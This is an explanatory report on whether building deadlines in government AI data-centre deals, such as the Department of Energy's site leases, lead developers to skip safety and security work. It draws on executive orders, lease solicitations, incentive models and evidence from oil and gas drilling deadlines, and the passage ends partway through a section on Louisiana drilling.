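# Do deployment deadlines in public AI deals lead developers to cut corners on safety?

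## Public AI deals with building deadlines, and what the clauses say

In a public AI deal, a government helps a company build and run a data centre for AI. A data centre is a large building full of computers, and the biggest ones for AI draw as much electricity as a city. The government typically offers land, quicker permits, and help with power or finance, while the company provides the money and does the building. The orders and tenders behind these deals often set dates for starting construction or for having the whole site running.

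The deadlines raise a safety concern because a company that is running late can save time by putting tired crews on night shifts, switching on computers before anyone has checked who can access them, or testing a new AI model for two weeks instead of six. Whether building deadlines push companies into such shortcuts is an open question. Developers were still negotiating leases on American federal land in the summer of 2026, so there is little to observe yet. Most of the evidence comes from similar, older deals, such as oil and gas leases and radio spectrum licences.

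Several governments make offers of this sort. Britain has AI Growth Zones, which offer help with planning permission and power. Abu Dhabi is hosting a very large campus built with American partners, and the European Union plans to co-finance what it calls AI gigafactories. The American federal programme's documents are public, from the presidential order to the request for bids, so anyone can compare its dates with its safety terms.

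### What each side gives, and why there are dates

The Department of Energy owns large tracts around its laboratories and around the old plants that enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. Its *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which invites bids for about 245 acres at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, gives the clearest account of the terms on which it offers such land. The winner would take the land as is and pay to use it. It would also pay for design, permits, construction, power connections and taxes, post a bond to cover demolition, and restore the ground at the end. The department did not commit to buying any computing or power from the project.

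In return, the company gets a site close to major transmission lines. The department runs the environmental review and has undertaken to make such reviews as efficient as it can. On one of the two Oak Ridge tracts, the company is exempt from local zoning rules. If the project qualifies, the company can apply for a federal loan of up to 80 percent of eligible costs. But at Idaho National Laboratory, the department would not supply electricity from its own network, water rights or a fibre-optic connection, according to *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, the law firm Hogan Lovells' account of the briefing for bidders.

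One reason to set building deadlines is to discourage companies from leaving leased land idle. A company that holds a lease without building keeps everyone else off the site, and a deadline gives the landlord grounds to complain. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), Tim Walsh, the official in charge of cleaning up the old nuclear sites, said the aim was to put federal land back to productive use.

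The other reason, which officials emphasize more, is rivalry with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in the same announcement that the government was using its land to make sure the United States "wins the AI race". *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026), a news report on that deal, links it to the administration's aim of AI superiority over China. Federal land also helps officials get past growing local opposition to data centres, according to *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

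The two reasons have different implications for safety. A landlord worried about idle land only needs to see steady work and can accept a delay that has a good cause. But a government that believes it is in a race loses something with every month of delay, whatever the cause. At Oak Ridge, the same department would be both landlord and environmental reviewer. It would also authorise a nuclear reactor, if the developer chose that route.

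### The target dates in Order 14141

President Joe Biden set the most specific dates. On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, he signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It told the Departments of Defense and Energy to look for at least three sites each for "frontier" AI data centres, meaning ones able to develop a model that roughly matches or beats the best of its day. The departments had tight deadlines of their own. They had to identify sites by February 28, open a call for bids by March 31 that would close within 30 days, and name winners by June 30.

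Section 4(h) of the order lists ten terms for the leases. Under term (i), each lease was to set targets of starting construction by January 1, 2026 and reaching full-capacity operation by December 31, 2027. Full-capacity operation means that a data centre is running at the full power and computing load it was designed for.

Two of the other terms directly concerned safety. Term (iv) required companies to follow cyber, physical and supply-chain security standards that protected model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Term (v) required data-centre owners or operators to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, then the government's body for testing AI models. The memorandum would cover joint research and evaluations to assess national-security and other significant risks of models developed or run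 at the site. The remaining terms dealt with clean power, costs, investors, government use of the models, spare computing for small firms and American-made chips.

A hard deadline is a date whose miss triggers a stated loss, such as losing the lease or the money. Term (i) was a good deal softer:

- Biden called the dates a target, and section 4(h) attaches no fee or forfeiture to missing them.
- The target was subject to "fulfillment of relevant statutory and regulatory requirements", so a company waiting on a slow permit had an answer ready.
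- The departments had to include the ten terms only so far as their legal powers and the public interest allowed.

The order did not require a penalty for missing the target, but it allowed a department to write one into a particular lease.

The dates were flexible but left little time. A company chosen on June 30, 2025 would have had six months to finish its design, raise money, get permits and break ground, then two years to build and fill the site. Biden wanted the agencies to finish all the permitting by the end of 2025. If they ran late, the company would have had less time to build unless the later date moved too.

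Term (i) was also not linked to terms (iv) and (v), so a company could count as being on time without showing that it met the security standards. Term (v) required only a signed agreement to cooperate, not any particular test result before the site opened or a model went into use. The exception for legal requirements covered statutes and regulations, while the security standards and the memorandum were terms of a contract. It is therefore unclear whether a company that was late because it was still fixing its security could have claimed the exception. This hardly matters while missing the date carries no penalty, but it would matter a lot if a penalty were added.

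On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). Section 4 revokes Order 14141, which removed both the schedule pressure on developers and the safety terms. Trump kept the offer of federal land and added an initiative for loans, grants and tax incentives. He also told agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centres and the equipment and power plants that serve them. The new order's deadlines of 10, 30 and 180 days apply to agencies. It sets no date by which a developer must build, and it has no counterpart to the earlier security standards for model weights or the memorandum on evaluations.

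### From sixteen sites to a handful of negotiations

The Energy Department briefly kept a version of these dates. In April 2025, while Order 14141 was still in force, it published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), a questionnaire for industry covering 16 possible sites. The department sought to have construction begin by the end of 2025 and aimed to start operation by the end of 2027. That target was looser than Biden's, since a site can start operating long before it reaches full capacity. The department asked which building methods could speed the work while still meeting all standards and codes, and what problems companies foresaw with the timeline, physical security and cybersecurity.

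On July 24, the day after Trump's order, the Department of Energy picked four of the sixteen: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and the former uranium plant at Paducah, Kentucky. It requested bids between September and the end of October. Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, a law firm's comparison of all four, describes sites ranging from 245 acres at Oak Ridge to 44,000 acres marked for rapid deployment in Idaho.

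Calendar dates had by now given way to durations. McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*, set out the lease periods in the Idaho request:

- development, 6 to 18 months, for permits, finance, design and ordering the equipment that takes longest to arrive;
- construction, one to two years, in line with commercial best practice for that type of project;
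- operation, ten years or more, with possible renewals.

Development and construction together take between 18 and 42 months. Biden's timetable allowed 30 months from the choice of a winner to full capacity, which matches the Idaho request's shortest development period combined with its longest construction period. The new durations therefore permit both slower and much faster projects than Order 14141 did. The bigger change is that they run from the signing of a lease, so any delay before signing moves the deadline back, whereas Order 14141's deadline of December 31, 2027 was fixed however long the government took.

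The government took about ten months to choose a company for the Savannah River land, which belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the department that looks after nuclear weapons. The agency issued its request in September 2025 (NNSA, 2025), and bidding closed in early December. When a reporter asked in early 2026 when it would decide, a spokesperson answered that the agency "does not share timelines for contract awards" (Exchange Monitor, *RadWaste & Materials Monitor Vol. 19 No. 04*). On July 20, 2026, it chose Amentum, an engineering and services contractor, to negotiate a phased lease for a one-gigawatt data centre with about two gigawatts of its own generation, gas at first and nuclear later. The choice is not a final award, and any agreement still depends on the negotiations, permits, and safety and security evaluations (NNSA, 2026). The announcement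 promises rapid construction but gives no dates.

The Paducah site went to the investment firm Brookfield, with the energy company NextEra building the power supply. The Department of Energy put the private investment at more than $100 billion and the campus at 1.8 gigawatts, and said it expected construction to finish in 2031. That date is at most a target, and it is later than the 42 months from the announcement that the department's own ranges would allow. However, those ranges cover only the data centre, and the Paducah plan also includes two gigawatts of new gas generation.

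The programme has stalled at Oak Ridge, where the department received proposals by its December 2025 closing date and then turned them down, at least for now. In *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, Pounds reported in late August 2026 that the department would concentrate on completing and signing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, Ohio. Portsmouth is another former uranium plant, and was not among the four sites of July 2025. The only reason a department spokesman gave was that it was focusing resources elsewhere.

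No leases had been signed at these sites by the end of 2025, the target for breaking ground. No developer lost anything when the target was missed, because none had a lease yet. Most of the visible delay came from the government.

### What happens if the builder is late

The Oak Ridge request never produced a lease, but it shows in detail how the Department of Energy approached delays. Bidders had to offer an "aggressive, yet achievable" timeline, with the same ranges as in Idaho. Perkins Coie quotes this wording as the department's expectation in its comparison of the four solicitations. The department also asked for a list of milestones, such as starting construction, so that it could track progress, and suggested that bidders include contingency plans in case the schedule slipped. Given this mild wording, the department probably did not plan to evict anyone who missed a milestone.

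The request sets no fee, fine or loss of land for finishing a building late. The government reserves the right to end the lease "under certain conditions to be defined" in the lease itself, but the few conditions the department named in advance do not include lateness. It could end the lease over a serious security risk that the developer could not fix, or over undue foreign influence. It would also end a conditional lease if it decided, after the environmental review, not to go ahead. Going by the published text alone, a developer at Oak Ridge risked more by skimping on security than by opening six months late.

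The negotiated lease could have reversed that order, because ending it would have been extremely expensive for the developer. On termination, the developer must clear the site at its own cost or, if the government prefers to keep the buildings, hand them over without payment. If a lease had listed a missed construction date among the grounds for termination, a developer one week late could have lost a half-finished data centre worth billions, the same loss as if it were two years late. This would have been a cliff penalty, a large loss that falls all at once when the date passes. Gentler designs exist, such as a sum owed for each day of delay.

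The Oak Ridge papers contain two hard deadlines, both for paperwork rather than for finishing a building. The department wanted to finish lease negotiations within 90 days of the close of bidding, after which they would end automatically unless it extended them in writing. Rushed negotiations could leave a lease with thin safety terms. One of the federal loan programmes open to such projects also requires a conditional commitment from the government by September 30, 2028, so a company relying on that money has a strong reason to have its application ready by then.

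Bidding can also create schedule pressure, because a company that wants the site has a reason to promise a short schedule. After selection, it fills in a term sheet that must reflect its bid, and the term sheet then guides the lease. An optimistic promise can therefore become the schedule the company has to meet. The scoring at Oak Ridge limited this pressure somewhat. Payment to the government and financial strength counted most, followed by the bidder's organisation and track record. The project plan, which contains both the schedule and the security plan, shared last place with the general description of the project, so the scoring gave bidders little reward for a short schedule or a good security plan. However, the department would open negotiations with the bidders best suited to "rapidly developing" computing capacity, which gave them a reason to promise speed.

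Permitting delays can make such a promise harder to keep. Perkins Coie warned that federal permitting could make aggressive construction timelines hard to meet. At Oak Ridge, a developer could normally draw up designs and apply for permits before the environmental review was complete, but could not disturb the ground. If the review runs late and the opening date stays fixed, construction crews have to make up the lost time.

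Trump's order also lets the Secretary of Defense competitively lease space on military bases for large data centres, "subject to security and force protection considerations". The order sets no building date for these leases, though an individual lease may have one.

| Order, request or deal | Date | Stated consequence of a miss | Safety terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14141, section 4(h), revoked July 2025 | Target: start by January 1, 2026; full capacity by December 31, 2027 | None | Security standards, including for model weights; memorandum on model evaluations |
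| Order 14318, leases on military bases | None in the order | None in the order | Security and force protection |
| Idaho request, 2025 | Development 6 to 18 months; construction 1 to 2 years | Left to the negotiated lease | Secure infrastructure is a stated aim; details left to the lease |
| Oak Ridge request, 2025, proposals turned down | Same ranges as Idaho; 90 days to negotiate | None for a late building; talks lapse unless extended | Security plan; injury records; ban on uses that endanger workers or the public |
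| Savannah River, Amentum, in negotiation July 2026 | None announced | None announced | Safety and security evaluations before any final lease |
| Paducah, Brookfield, lease unsigned August 2026 | Completion expected in 2031 | None announced | None announced |

The leases will settle the terms that these documents leave open. In late August 2026 the department had not yet completed the leases for Paducah and Portsmouth, and Amentum had only just begun to negotiate. The Oak Ridge request lists a draft ground lease as its last appendix but gives only a sentence on the draft's purpose. Until signed leases are public, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether a developer that misses a milestone will lose its site, pay a daily fee or face no formal penalty.

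### Three kinds of safety

"Safety" covers three different things in these documents, and a deadline could damage one of them and leave the others alone.

Worker and plant safety covers injuries and equipment failures, such as falls, electric shocks, fires and faults in an adjacent power plant. The Department of Energy asked Oak Ridge bidders for injury statistics from similar past projects, including cases in which a worker missed days or had to change duties. It also banned any use of the land that would undermine adequate protection of the workforce or the community. Under Order 14141, the departments would have weighed bidders' safety measures, labour standards and public-health protections when choosing winners. Ordinary state and federal law also applies, whatever the lease contains.

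Security means keeping intruders, spies and tampered parts out of the site and preventing the theft of model weights. It was the best covered of the three at Oak Ridge. Every bidder had to submit a plan for cyber, physical and supply-chain risks. The department would keep reviewing security for the life of the lease and could end the lease if a serious risk remained. Whether a fast build leaves enough time for this work depends on how long practical tasks take, such as installing cameras, setting up access controls and checking networks.

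The texts contain almost nothing about testing AI models for dangerous abilities or bad behavior before people rely on them. The main provision, term (v) of Order 14141, ended when the order was revoked. The Oak Ridge request lists 17 elements for the project plan, including water efficiency, waste heat and community outreach, but none of them is an evaluation of the models that will run on the site.

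The omission makes some sense, because the companies taking on these leases are builders and operators. Neither Brookfield nor Amentum is known for training frontier models, and the AI company will probably be their customer. The word "developer" therefore covers two parties. The site developer holds the lease and is under direct pressure to meet its dates, and its shortcuts would result in injuries, faulty equipment or weak security. The dates affect the model developer only if they change when it gets its computers, and it can train or release a model elsewhere in the meantime. A construction deadline could lead to hasty model testing, but less directly than it could lead to an injury on the building site.

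### Three questions for the evidence

Showing that a deadline caused a shortcut takes answers to three separate questions. People who argue about these deals tend to run them together.

- Does the date speed the work? A date with no penalty may change nothing, and a firm can meet a badly written one with a token start, such as a cleared field and a fence. The best evidence is a comparison of similar projects with and without a date, or a burst of activity just before it.
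- Does the speed cost safety? A fast project can be a well-planned one with plenty of slack, meaning spare time in the schedule. Answering this takes records of injuries, defects, break-ins or skipped tests, measured against the amount of work done, because a busier site has more accidents even if nobody is careless.
- Would commercial pressure have done the same without the date? A company that has borrowed billions for computers wants them earning as soon as possible, and its lenders and customers may hold it to stricter dates than any government does.

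The question about commercial pressure is the hardest to answer for AI because the department based its construction periods on commercial best practice. It wrote in the Oak Ridge request that it wanted rapid development "to meet commercial market needs". If that describes the market correctly, most bidders would have been hurrying anyway. A government deadline would then add pressure mainly when a company would otherwise have chosen to wait because demand for computing had fallen, finance had become expensive, or an inspector had found a problem that would take a month to fix.

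## When a deadline makes cutting a corner pay

A developer that is running late can hire more people, ask for more time, or open late and accept the consequences. It can also skip work whose absence nobody is likely to notice, such as a test of the backup power. Skipping the test is a gamble, because it improves the chance of meeting the date but leaves some risk of an expensive failure later. For a developer that counts only its own money, the gamble pays when

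(fall in the chance of missing the date) × (loss from missing it) > (developer's own expected cost from the shortcut)

where the expected cost of a failure is its size multiplied by its probability. Four things determine which side is bigger:

- The penalty. A late developer may lose a fee or a lease, and it may also lose customers and revenue.
- Slack. A developer with three spare months will probably meet the date even if it runs every test, so skipping one gains it little.
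- Visibility. An inspector can see that a fire door is missing. It is much harder to see that a technician checked only half of a network's access rules, and if this causes trouble two years later, perhaps nobody will trace it.
- Who bears the harm. The developer pays for its own burnt-out equipment. An injury falls mostly on the worker, and a theft of model weights mostly on the AI company and the public.

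### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer has a 50 percent chance of missing its date if it runs a 40-day test of the power system, and a 20 percent chance if it skips the test. Missing the date brings a cliff penalty of $200 million. Skipping the test carries a 2 percent chance of a failure that costs the developer $1 billion.

Skipping the test lowers the chance of missing the deadline by 30 percentage points, which is worth $60 million to the developer. The expected cost of skipping it is $20 million, so the developer comes out $40 million ahead on average.

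The table compares this case with two others. In one, the contract sets damages of $0.5 million for each late day instead of the cliff, and all 40 days saved would have been late. In the other, there is no public deadline, but the site would earn $3 million for each day it opened sooner.

| What lateness costs | Expected gain from skipping the test | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff penalty of $200m | 30% × $200m = $60m | $20m | The shortcut pays |
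| Per-day damages of $0.5m | 40 × $0.5m = $20m | $20m | Break-even |
| No clause; $3m of revenue a day | 40 × $3m = $120m | $20m | The shortcut pays |

The shortcut would stop paying if the cliff penalty fell below about $67 million or the chance of failure rose above 6 percent. Developers rarely know such probabilities well, so an optimistic manager could easily be wrong in either direction about whether the shortcut pays.

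The example also leaves out everyone else's losses. Suppose the same failure would cost neighbours and customers another $3 billion that the developer never has to pay. The total expected harm is then $80 million, but the developer still counts only its own $20 million and skips the test. The $60 million gain is mostly not a gain to society, because a penalty only moves money or land from one party to another, and the public benefits only from having the site open sooner.

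Inspection may not deter a developer from skipping a test if there is no penalty for getting caught. Suppose an inspector catches half of all skipped tests and sends the developer back to run them, early enough that the attempt causes no delay. The expected gain and expected cost of trying to skip a test both halve, to $30 million and $10 million, so trying is still worthwhile. Running the test would become the better choice only if the developer faced a separate penalty of more than $40 million for getting caught.

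### Cliff penalties and daily damages

A cliff penalty puts the most pressure on projects that could narrowly make or miss the deadline. If a project has plenty of slack, skipping the test might cut the chance of a miss from 3 percent to 1 percent, which is worth only $4 million. If a project is hopelessly late, skipping it might cut the chance from 99 percent to 97 percent, which is worth the same amount. The gain reaches tens of millions only for projects in between. If developers respond to this incentive, activity should cluster just before the deadline, which can be tested using records of drilling on oil and gas leases.

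Under per-day damages, a project that is comfortably on time gains nothing from the shortcut, while one that is already a year late still saves $20 million by finishing 40 days sooner. The daily rate matters as much as the design of the penalty. At $1.5 million a day, finishing 40 days sooner would save $60 million, the same as under the cliff. Daily damages therefore do not protect safety by themselves, though they spare a developer from losing everything because of one last test.

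Economists have studied which kind of deadline is best for the party that sets it. *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) models a sponsor who cannot observe setbacks and has to rely on the contractor's reports. The best contract in that model has a soft deadline and a final payment proportional to the time left on the schedule, so each day of delay costs the contractor the same amount. *Designing Deadlines* (Madsen, 2022) models an expert who wants to prolong the job. The best contract in that case starts with a hard deadline that becomes softer if the project performs badly.

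Both models mainly concern people who delay. Varas (2018) modelled the opposite danger in *Managerial Short-Termism, Turnover Policy, and the Dynamics of Incentives*, where a manager can finish sooner by lowering quality, which the owner observes only imperfectly. The owner can counter this by tying pay to long-term outcomes and reducing the threat of dismissal. A hard deadline is therefore easier to defend when the government mainly fears idle land, and riskier when it cannot tell whether the developer did the safety work.

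### When commercial pressure is already enough

A public deadline may add little pressure on a developer that already loses millions of dollars a day by being late. IREN (2025), a bitcoin-mining company that is moving into AI, announced a five-year contract worth about $9.7 billion to supply Microsoft with about 200 megawatts of computing from its campus at Childress, Texas. IREN expects the contract to bring in about $1.94 billion a year at full operation, or $5.3 million a day. Forty days of that revenue is about $213 million, more than the entire cliff penalty in the example.

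Revenue overstates the cost of a delay, however. IREN told investors that the obligations under the contract begin only after a delivery acceptance process, so a late start may only postpone much of the income. But the company cannot get back the interest on its loans or the useful life of chips that sit idle. It agreed to pay about $5.8 billion for the chips and related equipment. If these lose their value evenly over five years, each idle day wastes about $3.2 million. In the worked example, the shortcut broke even when a delay cost $0.5 million a day.

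IREN also faces a private cliff penalty. Microsoft could terminate the contract if IREN missed the delivery timeline, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. The Block's *IREN delivers first of four AI cloud deployments to Microsoft* (2026) reports that IREN borrowed $3.65 billion in June 2026 on the basis of this contract. If Microsoft left, IREN would still owe that money, and few public landlords could threaten a developer with a penalty that severe.

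The law firm Bracewell (2025) describes agreed damages for late completion as common in data-centre construction contracts. Another firm, DLA Piper (2025), reports that tenants increasingly demand the right to end their leases, partly to protect themselves against construction delays. Several tenants ended leases or withdrew from large commitments in 2025, leaving developers with empty buildings. But this trend may be reversing. A lawyer told Facilities Dive that landlords were increasingly resisting clauses that let tenants terminate over missed milestones, because lenders will not finance a project whose tenant can easily leave.

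The insurance broker Gallagher warns that a developer may owe its tenants much more for a delay than it can recover from its builders, because construction contracts often cap the builders' liability. The developer then has a stronger reason to hurry than the builder who runs the tests, and shortcuts may start with the developer pressing the builder to rush. An extension from the government may not help much. The law firm Quinn Emanuel points out in a client alert that relief under one agreement may not carry over to the customer contracts and loans that depend on the same opening date.

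This suggests that commercial pressure would often outweigh a public deadline. In the example, the developer skips the test for the revenue alone, so adding a $200 million penalty does not change its decision. But the penalty could lead it to take a more dangerous shortcut. Suppose another shortcut saves the same 40 days and has an expected cost of $150 million. The $120 million in revenue would not cover that cost, but adding the $60 million gain from the public cliff brings the total to $180 million, which would. A public date also matters more if it falls before the customer's date.

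### Austin's model: shortcuts to avoid looking bad

This section has so far treated the developer as a single decision-maker, but the person who skips a test may be an engineer who worries more about a career than about the company's losses. Robert Austin of Harvard Business School studied this problem in software development. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) describes one of his cases, in which a team was late installing software to run a new factory. The team took a shortcut that it knew would eventually crash the system, at a time when its own role would be less obvious. It met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

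*The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Austin, 2001) models the problem as a game between two developers who report to the same manager. Each has a probability *p* of getting a deadline that nobody could meet with good work. A developer with such a deadline can admit the delay or take a shortcut that the manager cannot detect. Neither developer knows whether the other's deadline is impossible.

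A developer who admits a delay while the colleague appears to be on time suffers a career penalty, *C*. If both admit delays, neither looks worse, so there is no penalty. Shortcuts damage the company's reputation, which hurts both developers. The damage is *Q*₁ if one of them takes a shortcut and a larger *Q*₂ if both do, but *C* is, by assumption, larger than either.

Suppose each developer expects the other to be honest. A developer with an impossible deadline then looks bad only if the colleague's deadline happens to be realistic, which has probability 1 − *p*. The expected embarrassment from honesty is (1 − *p*) × *C*, while a shortcut costs *Q*₁. Honesty is therefore the better choice when

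*p* ≥ 1 − *Q*₁/*C*.

With *C* = 4 and *Q*₁ = 2, the threshold is 0.5. If 40 percent of deadlines are impossible, a developer loses 2.4 by admitting that it is late and 2 by taking the shortcut, so both developers cut corners whenever they are short of time. If 60 percent are impossible, the loss from admitting lateness falls to 1.6, and both do better to admit it.

This leads to Austin's odd conclusion that very aggressive deadlines can eliminate shortcuts, because lateness becomes so common that it carries little stigma. For the same reason, adding slack does not always protect quality. In the model, if a manager adds enough slack to reduce impossible deadlines from 60 percent to 40 percent, lateness becomes embarrassing again and the share of tasks with a shortcut jumps from zero to 40 percent. Adding much more slack would lower that share, but it would return to zero only when no deadlines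 were impossible. Austin advised keeping two sets of dates, with generous estimates for planning and tight targets that nobody expects the staff to meet regularly.

In the model, a developer who expects the colleague to take shortcuts does better by taking them too, at any value of *p*, because an honest developer would look bad every time. Above the threshold, the two can therefore settle into either honesty or cutting corners. Austin assumes that they will settle on honesty because it is better for both, which is a weakness of the model because a team with bad habits may never do so.

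*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental tests of the model, using German students who were finishing a software course. In the first experiment, 48 students played the game for money without doing any programming. When 40 percent of deadlines were impossible, students who faced one admitted the delay 25 percent of the time. When 90 percent were impossible, they admitted it 79 percent of the time. The change was more gradual than Austin predicted, and many students still took shortcuts when the share of impossible deadlines was well above the theoretical threshold of 50 percent.

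The second experiment, in which 124 students built simple web pages, gives the theory much less support. Honesty rose from 43 percent to 60 percent as impossible deadlines became more common. That difference was statistically significant when Basten and colleagues counted every decision separately, but they found no significant trend when they compared pairs of students. The total number of shortcuts also rose, from 92 in 352 tasks when 40 percent of deadlines were impossible to 127 in 352 when 90 percent were, because students faced many more impossible deadlines. In the first experiment the total had fallen, from 172 to 110 in 576 tasks. For safety, the total matters more than the share of honest answers, so these results are a poor reason to set impossible deadlines.

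Austin's model is also hard to apply to public AI deals. The career penalty shrinks when everybody is late, but a company that loses its lease loses the same amount however many others lose theirs. Austin's mechanism would work only if the government responded to widespread delays by extending everyone's dates. Someone would also need to measure the penalties to know which side of the threshold a project was on. Derek Jones, who writes the blog *The Shape of Code*, calls the analysis interesting but of no practical use, because reasonable estimates of its variables do not exist. The same complaint applies to the probabilities in the worked example. Such models are more useful for judging whether a contract change encourages or discourages skipping tests than for predicting how many tests people will skip.

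### Oliva and Sterman's model: when the shortcut becomes the standard

Austin's developers know when they are taking a shortcut, but over time people may stop noticing. *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* (Oliva and Sterman, 2001) models how this happens in service businesses, where customers find quality hard to judge and most of the cost is staff time. Oliva and Sterman fitted the model to a consumer-lending centre at a large British bank, using statistical estimates, interviews, observation and the bank's records.

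When demand exceeds what the staff can handle, they can work longer hours or spend less time on each customer. Overtime is tiring and shows up in the accounts. Spending less time per customer is easier to hide, and it clears the backlog. Managers then see a team that is coping and have no obvious reason to hire. Staff and managers gradually come to see the shorter time as normal and plan the next period's work around it.

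Oliva and Sterman found that temporary shortages of capacity at the bank led to a permanent fall in service standards and a loss of revenue. When standards don't recover, each busy period can start from the lower standard left by the one before.

The same could happen with the testing of power, cooling and security systems at a data centre. Most skipped tests have no visible consequence. If each skipped test independently has a 2 percent chance of leading to a failure, a manager who skips ten to meet a deadline has about an 82 percent chance of seeing no failure. The manager could then reasonably but wrongly conclude that the tests were unnecessary, and allow less time for them at later sites, even those without a deadline.

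The bank model applies only roughly to building sites, because a customer who gets a hurried loan interview may never find out what was missing, whereas a crane accident is obvious to everyone. The model probably fits security reviews and equipment checks better than falls and electric shocks. It also fits a company that builds one site after another with the same crews better than one that assembles a new team each time.

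### Reputation, liability, insurance and extra crews

The shortcut pays in the worked example partly because its expected cost, $20 million, is small. Several forces could raise that cost. We can look for evidence of whether they matter in practice at companies trying to meet stock-market analysts' quarterly profit forecasts, where a small miss can also be very expensive. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), by the accounting researchers Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22 percent after it missed a forecast by one cent.

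Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared American workplace injury records with company results. Injury rates were about 12 percent higher at firms that met or just beat earnings forecasts than at other firms. The sample contained 35,350 yearly observations of workplaces at 868 firms, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), a repost of an article by the two researchers. The extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and cuts to a category of spending that includes training and oversight.

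The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raise a firm's workers' compensation costs more, and among firms with a lot of government contracts. Caskey and Ozel explain the last result by noting that governments often restrict or exclude bidders with poor safety records. One would expect these results if managers respond to the cost side of the inequality. They are also encouraging for public AI deals, where the government could refuse future land to a developer with a bad record.

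The study does not prove that the forecasts caused the injuries, because firms that narrowly meet a forecast may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. The sample also left out regulated industries, and the study looked at profit targets rather than construction dates. Still, it is useful evidence about cliffs in general, because injuries were higher at firms that narrowly met the forecast than at firms that missed or comfortably beat it.

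Concern for reputation deters shortcuts most when outsiders are watching. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at firms that more analysts follow, especially where internal governance is weak or few workers belong to unions. So the analysts whose forecasts put pressure on firms may also discourage shortcuts. But outsiders can count injuries and have no comparable way to count skipped security checks, so concern for reputation probably does more to protect a developer's workers than its model weights.

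Legal liability can also fail because developers often put a large project into a separate company, which can lose no more than it owns. If the company in the example has only $300 million, a $1 billion failure costs it at most $300 million, and the expected cost of skipping the test falls from $20 million to $6 million. A guarantee from the parent company would fix this, but the bond that the Department of Energy wanted at Oak Ridge would not, because it covered only demolition.

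Insurance can make developers more or less likely to cut corners. If an insurer covers the failure and charges the same premium whether or not the developer runs the test, the developer has even less reason to run it. If the insurer sends its own engineers or raises the premium for careless sites, the shortcut becomes less attractive. The link between forecasts and injuries is weaker in states with higher compensation costs, which suggests that firms respond when injuries become more expensive.

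A developer that is running late may be able to add capacity, such as night shifts, instead of cutting corners. Basten and colleagues acknowledge that their game leaves out people who respond to an impossible deadline this way. If an extra crew could save the same 40 days for $15 million, the developer would hire the crew and run the test, because the shortcut has an expected cost of $20 million. If the crew cost $30 million, skipping the test would be cheaper. Extra spending may also not save time when a test needs scarce specialists or has to run for a fixed number of days, and extra crews and long shifts can themselves cause injuries.

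A developer can't skip some tests because it needs them to meet the deadline. JD Supra's *Critical Performance Guarantees in Data Center Construction Contracts* recommends testing the whole site under simulated failures well before the customer moves in, to leave time for repairs. It also suggests making the final payment depend on these tests and having an independent firm check the results. A builder on those terms would gain nothing by handing over an untested power system. But a data-centre customer mostly cares whether its computers will keep running, so it has less reason to insist on proof that the crews were rested or that nobody tampered with the parts. A developer under pressure will try to save time on work that neither the customer nor the government checks.

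## Drill-or-lose clauses in oil and gas leases

American oil and gas leases almost always set a deadline for drilling. The company pays the mineral owner a fee on signing and promises a royalty, usually between 12.5 and 25 percent of revenue. It must then drill a productive well within a fixed period, called the primary term, or lose the lease. If it succeeds, it keeps the lease for as long as production continues. The primary term is one form of diligence clause, a provision that requires the leaseholder to develop the site within a set time or give it up.

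Primary terms typically last three to ten years. On federal land they usually last ten years, and offshore they last five, eight or ten, depending on water depth, according to BSEE, the federal bureau that regulates offshore drilling safety.

Landowners and governments have reason to want such a clause, since they earn no royalty until the company produces something, and the company may prefer to hold the lease until prices rise. When a primary term runs out, the owner can offer the land to someone else or bargain again with the same company.

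The penalty for missing the deadline is losing the lease outright, but leases typically let a company stay past the date while it is actively drilling or fracking a well. The company only has to start on time, so it rushes mainly to get permits, prepare the site and find a rig. A deadline for full-capacity operation, like the target in Biden's order, would instead put the time pressure on the end of a project, when most of the testing happens.

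### Louisiana's last-minute wells

*Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development* (Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis, 2024) studies how companies responded to primary terms in the Haynesville Shale, a gas field in Louisiana. State regulators there combine small leases into units of about one square mile. A single well keeps every current lease in its unit in force, and the company can then drill more wells there whenever it likes.

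The sample contains 1,226 units and 38,694 leases. About 92 percent of the leases had a primary term of three years, and 78 percent let the company pay to extend, nearly always by two years. Gas prices and leasing peaked in early 2008. Drilling peaked about two years later, shortly before many of the leases were due to expire.

Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis's *Supplement to "Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development"* (2024) explains how they measured bunching, a concentration of activity just before a deadline. For each unit, they compared the date drilling began on the first well with the date the first lease reached the end of its primary term. They counted the wells started in each quarter before and after expiry and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, with separate terms for the quarters on either side of the two deadlines. The curve estimates how many wells companies would have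 started in those quarters if the general trend had continued, and bunching is the number of wells above that estimate.

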